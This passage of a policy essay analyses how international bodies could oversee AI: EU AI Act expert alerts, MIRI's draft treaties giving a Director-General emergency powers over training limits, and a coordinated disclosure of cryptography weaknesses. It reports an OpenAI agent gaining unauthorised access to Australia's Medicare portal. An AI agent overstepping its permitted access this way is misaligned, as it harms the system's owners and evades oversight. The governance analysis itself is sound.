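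The experts can also alert the Commission if they suspect that a model belongs in the Act's strictest class, for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). A developer might make a dangerous model with less computing, for example by training it on the answers of a larger one. After an alert, the Commission can put such a model in the class because of what it can do, regardless of how much computing its training used.

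An alert must include the facts, the experts' reasons and a contact at the company. The Commission must inform a board of member states' representatives before it uses its powers to assess the matter. The Commission can demand documents, test the model or appoint outside experts to test it. If the tests raise serious concern, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

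The alert changes nobody's legal duties, so it needs no expiry date. Member states cannot vote to stop it, and the board cannot veto the investigation that follows. Under the Act, the experts who issue the alert don't have to decide whether a model should leave the market. The Commission makes that decision, after the company has had a chance to answer the evidence.

But the Commission decides whether to act on an alert. Under Article 90, it "may" use its powers, but it has no deadline and need not answer the experts or publish their alert. The Security Council's president, by contrast, must call a meeting when the Secretary-General invokes Article 99. During a trade dispute with Washington, the Commission might leave an alert about an American model unanswered for months. An AI treaty could keep the low standard of evidence for expert alerts and require a written reply within, say, ten days.

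The experts also depend on the Commission for information. They can ask it to demand records from a company, but it may refuse. Because their terms are short and renewable, an expert who embarrasses the Commission may not get a second term. That pressure is probably weaker on a large panel than on a single head, since the Commission would have to drop many people to change the panel's view.

### Who could have raised the Medicare breach?

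In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and nobody told the Australian government until September. An international official could have shortened that delay only if they had learned of the breach and been free to pass the news on.

| Body | Position in June 2026 | Was OpenAI bound to inform it? | Could it have warned Australia? |
|---|---|---|---|
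| UN scientific panel | Appointed in February | No | Only through its reports and briefings |
| Global Dialogue | About to hold its first session | No | Participants could have raised the subject |
| Shanghai organisation | Agreement not yet signed | No | No |
| EU experts and AI Office | Experts' alert power not yet in force | Possibly, through the AI Office | No formal channel |

The UN panel had the right to address every government through the Assembly, but it assesses published research, so a breach known only to a few people fell outside its work. If an employee had told one of the co-chairs in confidence, the co-chair would have had no investigators to check the story and no right to question OpenAI. Most scientists in that position would reasonably have stayed silent rather than repeat an unverified accusation.

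Governments could have discussed the danger at the Dialogue in Geneva, which met only weeks after the breach, but Australia had not heard of the breach and so could not raise it. The Shanghai organisation did not yet exist, and it would have been little help if it had, because neither the victim's government nor the company's belongs to it. Australian officials would also have been suspicious of a warning about an American company from a body based in China, even if the warning was accurate.

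The EU had the best chance. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". However, the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, severe damage to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI could have argued that unauthorised access to an Australian portal caused none of these. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so the reporting duty might not apply if the agent was running on an unreleased model.

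The experts also could not have sent an alert in June, because the provisions on qualified alerts and the Commission's powers to investigate took effect only on 2 August 2026. They could have sent one in August if they had known, but they would have needed to show a risk in Europe. That would not have been hard if the same model was on sale there, since an agent that gets into an Australian health portal might get into a French one. But the alert would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and Article 90 does not require the Office to pass it to a government outside the EU. The Act's confidentiality rules might also have made officials hesitate to share it.

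A bolder leader at any of these bodies would have made little difference, because companies did not have to inform the bodies, which also lacked a clear right to inform the affected government. An AI treaty could require companies to report within a deadline like the 24 hours that WHO gives states, starting when they discover that their AI system has got into someone else's system.

The head of an AI body should be able to warn the affected government privately, without a vote and on fairly weak evidence. A mistaken private warning would waste a few hours of a security team's time. If silence about a real breach would do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken warning, the head should give the warning whenever the probability of a breach is above 1 per cent. A public statement naming the company could do far more harm if it was wrong, so it should require stronger evidence and perhaps a second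 opinion.

If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers a breach, the company can avoid it by not looking. If OpenAI learned of the breach only in September, no reporting rule would have helped Australia in June. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do and letting inspectors check the records. It could also penalize companies much less for breaches they report promptly than for breaches that inspectors find.

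## Draft AI treaties that give a director-general emergency powers

Two draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would let one official tighten the legal limit on AI training in every member state, immediately and without a vote. MIRI's staff want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, because they expect it to cause human extinction if built with present methods.

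The earlier text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, open to all states and supervised by a council of fifteen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a smaller technical body under a council of two, the United States and China. No government has adopted either text, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist.

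Both drafts would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). This limit is strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before the runs began, and smaller runs would need no permission.

The head in both drafts is a Director-General with a four-year term, renewable once. If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can change the limit immediately for thirty days. The same power covers the number of AI chips an owner may keep together without declaring them, and the boundary of banned research. This is the strongest kind of provisional measure, because it makes illegal something that governments and companies were free to do the day before. The World Health Organization's temporary recommendations also expire, but states are free to ignore them.

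### A council of fifteen or a council of two

The drafts give the head nearly the same emergency power but put very different councils above it.

| Decision | Fifteen-member draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the head | Two thirds | Both governments |
| Keep an emergency change after day 30 | Majority of votes cast | Both governments |
| Approve a short-notice inspection | Majority | Both governments |
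| Overrule the technical staff | Probably a majority | Either government |
| Recall the head | Two thirds | Apparently both governments |

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on the larger council, but without a veto. The quorum would be ten members, so if only ten came and all of them voted, six votes would keep the head's change in force. Six members could also defeat the change by staying away, because the other nine could not hold a vote and the change would lapse.

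The draft does not specify whether a recall needs two thirds of all fifteen members or only of those voting. If all fifteen vote, it takes ten votes, so six members can block it. If only ten members vote and the rule counts only those voting, seven could remove the head. José Bustani lost his post at the chemical weapons body under a rule that ignored abstentions, so the founders of a new body should settle the question in advance.

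In the US–China draft, all "proactive" decisions of the council need consensus. The text does not define the word, but dismissing the head would almost certainly count. Neither government could therefore remove a head whom the other wanted to keep. Either could probably refuse a second term, however, because an appointment needs both. A head who wanted a second four-year term would have to satisfy two rival governments, while one who wanted only a single term would be quite safe. Neither draft requires the council to give reasons for a recall or to hear the head first.

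### Thirty days after a breakthrough

Suppose the agency's analysts discover that a laboratory has found a way to train models 7.2 times more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a gain of exactly that size, or about two years of ordinary progress. A lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP could now produce a model that would previously have needed 7.2 × 10²⁴. To give the limit its old effect, the head divides it by the gain:

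10²⁴ / 7.2 ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The table follows the change through both drafts, assuming that the head informs the council at once.

| Day | Fifteen-member draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lower limit binds every member | The lower limit binds every member |
| 1 | The head seeks consensus in the council | Either government can probably veto the change and restore the old limit |
| 2 | Without consensus after 24 hours, the council votes | The change stands if neither has vetoed it |
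| 30 | The change lapses unless a majority has approved it | The change lapses unless both have approved it |
| 31 | The head could apparently impose it again | The head could apparently impose it again, and either government could veto it again |

The table uses "probably" because the US–China draft is unclear about whether one government can end an emergency change early. Such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which could mean that nobody can end one sooner. But each government also has "veto power over decisions" by the technical body, and Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that any council member can veto its rapid decisions. On the more natural reading, a single government could cancel the cut on the first day. In the fifteen-member draft, it is unclear whether the old limit would return immediately or only on day 30 if the council voted the change down on day 2.

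Even a short gap in the limit could defeat it. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 of them would take less than three hours, and would reach the reduced limit in about 23 minutes. Real clusters of that size lose some efficiency, but a government that vetoed the cut in the morning could still let a company finish a run that evening.

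Two other rules in the US–China draft make such a veto less damaging. Inspectors from both countries must approve each run above 10²² FLOP in writing, so a Chinese inspector could refuse a new American run even after Washington had restored the old limit. Such runs may also use only methods on an approved list, which would not include a newly invented one. The veto would therefore mainly help secret projects, though it would also leave runs below 10²² FLOP free to use the new method. The head's emergency cut matters more in the fifteen-member draft, which has no list of approved methods and lets a run go ahead if the agency has not replied within thirty days, although the agency can extend that period.

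Lowering the limit would not be enough by itself. Both drafts let people keep up to sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside declared sites, partly because a forbidden project would take two years on that many chips, which is impractically long. With the new method, the same chips could produce a forbidden model in about 100 days. To restore the two-year delay, the head would also have to cut the permitted cluster to about two chips, worth roughly $70,000 at 2025 prices.

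That change would apply to many universities and small companies that had never dealt with the agency. When the treaty first takes effect, its members have 120 days to find large clusters and bring them into declared sites. Nobody could do the same for much smaller clusters within thirty days, and owners would have little reason to move their chips if they expected the order to lapse. Thirty days is enough for a rule that a data centre can obey by stopping a program, but a rule that requires people to move equipment needs more time and probably a council vote before it begins.

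The drafts also leave the head free to impose the same change again on day 31. In the fifteen-member draft, eight members might reject a cut every month and still lack the ten votes needed to recall the head who kept renewing it. A treaty could prevent this by forbidding the head to repeat a lapsed change without new evidence.

### Orders that do not expire

Both drafts also let the agency order a pause in one training run or a whole class of runs if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the agency considers the runs safe. As the agency's chief administrative officer, the head would presumably control this power. It is in some ways stronger than the thirty-day change, because the order has no expiry date and the council does not have to confirm it.

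A head who expected to lose the vote on day 30 could therefore try to pause every run that used the new method. The fifteen-member council would presumably need a majority to lift the pause, whereas it needs one to keep a cut in the training limit beyond day 30. A seven-to-seven split with one abstention would therefore end the cut but leave the pause in place. A similar blocking rule protects challenge inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites, but the pause binds a developer for as long as the head likes. In the US–China draft, either government could end the pause alone.

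The technical body in the US–China draft also decides whether its monitoring can adequately show what AI chips are doing. If it decides that it can't, the owners must switch the chips off. This could cost a company far more than a pause, because the same chips may be serving millions of customers with models that the treaty permits. It would be simpler and safer to put pauses, shutdowns and changes to the limit under the same thirty-day rule, so that the head could not choose a power because it is less tightly controlled.

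The head can change the training limit for all members but cannot send inspectors to a suspected site without approval. Under Article X of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, a majority of the council must approve the visit, and the inspected country must accept the individual inspectors. In the US–China draft, both governments must agree, so each can refuse an inspection on its own territory. Much of the head's evidence would therefore have to come from declared sites, whistleblowers and national intelligence services, which is a weak basis for an order that binds every member.

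### The case for speed

MIRI's staff defend the emergency power mainly on the grounds that AI progress can be sudden. Research cited by Scher and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. Governments would have time to adjust the limit if the decline were steady, but one invention could bring two years' progress with little warning. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so governments that wait for proof may find that the model already exists.

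The strongest part of this argument is that governments can more easily correct the mistake of halting a safe training run than the mistake of letting a dangerous one finish. They can let a halted run resume, but they cannot untrain a finished model, and anyone with a copy can keep using it. If the council needs several days to meet and a large data centre can finish a run in a few hours, someone has to be able to halt the run before the council meets.

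For the same reason, the head should be able to use the emergency power only to tighten the rules, a restriction that both drafts lack. A head who thought defenders urgently needed a stronger model to find software flaws could apparently raise the training limit for thirty days. That would be ample time to train one, and the council could not undo the training by voting against the increase afterwards.

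The annotations in *If Anyone Builds It* also defend giving technical staff so much responsibility, even though world leaders may hesitate to do so, on the grounds that technical experts may not trust governments to settle difficult technical questions or keep up with changes in the field. This is a good reason to have experts estimate the gain from a new method, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much economic harm a cut should cause, because that depends on what the members value.

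### Consent, error and capture

A state that ratified either treaty would have agreed to the emergency procedure, so it could not fairly call every cut illegitimate, but its consent would still be weak. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV*, changing the main text requires every member's acceptance, but a simple majority of the council can change the FLOP limit on which much of the treaty depends. A government that would never have signed a treaty with a limit of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP could be bound by that limit within a month.

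The US–China draft requires even less consent from other members, who have no vote on the limit, and the two powers can amend the treaty for everyone. A member that objected could leave, but only after giving a year's notice and giving up its large chip clusters or making them unusable. Scher and colleagues respond that power over the agreement should reflect who leads in AI, and that an agreement is easier to change when fewer governments must approve. Countries such as India, France and Brazil might accept this arrangement in an emergency, but they are unlikely to welcome it as a permanent one.

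The two powers might not accept it either. Michael Kratsios's rejection of "global governance of AI" applies at least as much to an official who could stop an American company's work overnight. Washington's veto answers part of that complaint, because Washington could end any order it was determined to oppose. But the veto also makes everyone else less confident that the limit will hold when an American company wants to exceed it.

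Errors are likely because the head would have to act on an early estimate. If further tests showed that the new method was only twice as efficient, not 7.2 times, the correct limit would have been 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and every run between 1.4 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have stopped needlessly. The main merit of the thirty-day expiry is that it caps this loss. The head could reduce the loss further by publishing a range for the estimated gain and having outside experts repeat the measurement in the first week.

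The phrase "inaction poses a security risk" would do little to prevent a hasty order. If a missed danger would do a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the head should act even when the chance of danger is one in a million. A treaty whose preamble predicts human extinction makes it easy for the head to apply this reasoning to almost any new method.

Not everyone shares that view of the danger. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, though many of them may still have thought it serious. Since governments and scientists disagree about how much harm a missed danger would do, a standard of evidence cannot restrain the head much, and most of the restraint has to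 come from votes and deadlines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in a note that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions if left unchecked.

The risk of capture, in which a government or company gains control of the head's decisions, differs between the two councils. A government would need many allies to control the fifteen-member council. In the US–China draft, one government could win over the head and then protect them from recall. The other could still veto the technical body's acts, so capture would be more likely to stop the body from acting than to let one government use it against the other. That inaction is tolerable if the aim is to prevent wrongful orders, but dangerous if the aim is to stop a fast training run.

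Adding members would make the paralysis worse. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states might join the council, and each would have its own veto. Suppose that each member has a 20 per cent chance of vetoing a justified cut, independently of the rest. With two members the cut survives with a probability of

0.8² = 64 per cent,

but with five members the figure is only 33 per cent. Fifteen members with the same odds, voting by majority, would approve it more than 99 times in 100. Governments do not vote independently, since allies follow one another and most would watch what Washington and Beijing did, so the real gap is smaller. But a majority rule clearly protects a justified order better than a set of vetoes does.

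A compromise could bar anyone from vetoing an emergency order for its first seven days. After that, either great power could end it. A company would face a week's delay, which is much easier to accept than a month, and the technical staff would have time to check their estimate before a veto was possible.

### Other ways to place the power

MIRI's drafts are among the few proposals detailed enough to compare. An earlier text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also has states promise not to develop AI beyond a computing limit, and adds a separate "Danger Threshold" at which they promise to regulate it. Fixed limits like these quickly become outdated as AI training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then after three years a training run will achieve with the same amount of computing what would take 27 times as much today.

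A treaty could deal with that steady improvement without relying on the head's discretion by dividing the limit by three every year unless the council voted for a different figure. The head would then need the emergency power less often, and only for sudden jumps. Members could also more easily notice if the head used it for something else.

The annotations in *If Anyone Builds It* suggest giving each technical definition its own procedure for changes, based on how much the definition affects people and how quickly technology might make it obsolete. That seems better than the draft's single rule. The training limit may need to change within an hour. The limit on how many chips a university may keep affects far more people, and changes to it could usually wait for a vote. The definition of banned research may need the most protection, because a careless change could expose scientists to punishment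 for work they had already begun.

A forum post titled *new ai safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that would spread the power to halt AI development among several institutions. For AI development above a computing threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes, most of them government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of models, security and company management. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. No single official could stop a company's work, and a government that wanted to prevent a pause would have to pressure several institutes.

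The voting rule would affect whether such a network raised too many false alarms or missed too many dangerous models. For example, ten institutes might each have a 5 per cent chance of judging a safe model dangerous and a 90 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous one.

| Institutes needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a safe model | Chance of pausing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 40 per cent | Almost certain |
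| Any three | 1 per cent | Almost certain |
| All ten | Almost none | 35 per cent |

These figures assume that the institutes make their mistakes independently, but they would share tests, data and staff from the same few laboratories, so they would often be wrong together. Requiring a few signatures would probably still work better than requiring one or all. The institutes would also answer to their own governments, and if a British institute voted to stop an American company, it would look like Britain stopping it. An international head has a better claim to neutrality, and the same method could be applied by requiring the head to get the agreement of, say, two of five independent scientists before issuing an order.

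### Publishing a danger that others could exploit

An emergency cut in the training limit reveals information about the breakthrough that prompted it. If the limit fell from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, anyone, including rival laboratories, could divide the two figures and infer that somebody had found a method about seven times more efficient. The head could disguise the exact gain by rounding the new limit down to 10²³, but could hardly hide that there had been a breakthrough.

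The evidence for the cut could be as dangerous to share as a record of how a model broke into a network. Council members asked to confirm the cut would reasonably want proof that the new method works. Under the draft with a fifteen-member council, giving them that proof could reveal the method to fifteen governments, each of which could use it in secret.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIII* lets the agency give members or the public detailed information if the Director-General thinks it "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction". The US–China draft has the same provision. MIRI's *Summary* describes the details of test results as secret by default. The provision leaves the Director-General alone to judge the evidence, but allows disclosure only for this narrow purpose. It would not seem to cover a model that could empty bank accounts without threatening humanity's survival.

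Publication may still be the head's most independent power under the US–China draft, because a veto can restore a training limit but cannot undo publication. If Washington and Beijing both decided to relax the limit to benefit their own companies, no other member could stop them, and the head could only make the decision public. The two governments could recall the head afterwards, but by then they would have to explain why.

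A real case of dangerous knowledge became public on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and its rival Anthropic issued a joint statement. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

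Their statement warned that the weaknesses exist, but said that they pose no immediate threat to the public and that newer "post-quantum" standards do not share them. It urged everyone to switch to those standards and said the companies aimed to do so themselves in the first half of 2027. The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, how the researchers had found the flaws and exactly when they had found them, so an organisation could act on the warning without learning how to carry out an attack.

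Readers had to take the central claim on trust because only a small circle of people could check it. Confirmation from another source helped. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", though he did not explain what it was. The head of an AI body could also confirm such claims, and might persuade governments that distrust both American companies and their British allies.

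Even a careful warning helps attackers a little, because it tells them that a search will succeed. Axios described the problem as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. The warning is still worthwhile if it shortens the period of exposure enough. Suppose that without one, organisations would take 24 months to replace the weak codes, and that hostile groups would have a 3 per cent chance each month of finding the flaw. The chance that they find it in time is

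1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52 per cent.

If a warning doubled the monthly chance to 6 per cent but cut the replacement time to seven months, the figure would fall to 35 per cent. A warning about a flaw that nobody could repair would only raise the danger, so the head should first ask whether a remedy exists. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and a third group could presumably do so too, which is another reason to avoid long secrecy.

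Stopping the research is another possible response. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked the companies to suspend this work. HeadTopics describes a narrower request, that only small teams working closely with the agency should continue. The companies appear to have carried on, and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did restrict access to the findings and announced further safeguards on their models, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* also reported.

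The emergency powers in MIRI's drafts would not have fitted this case. The companies had already trained the models, and the danger came from their use, which a lower training limit would not have affected. The drafts restrict research towards superintelligence, and research on codes does not obviously count as that. Scher and colleagues accept that their framework concentrates on training, and that controlling the use of finished models would require more invasive measures. They wanted governments to act before such models existed. A treaty negotiated now would have to let the head at least demand that a company temporarily restrict access to a dangerous model.

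Sharing the details among governments would have raised a harder problem. Whoever first learns of a weakness in widely used encryption can read other people's messages until they change their systems. The US–China draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both governments and forbids it to "filter or withhold" anything. If the body had learned of the flaws, each power would have received the means to attack the other. They might have hurried to repair their own systems, but every other country would have been exposed to both of them.

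The head of an AI body could avoid this by separating the warning from the method. Every member would receive the warning on the same day, with the remedy and a deadline for completing it. Only a few cleared experts would see the method, as with sensitive test results, and they would confirm in writing that the danger was real. The head could issue the warning alone, but would need the experts' agreement to release the method, even to a government that paid a large share of the budget.
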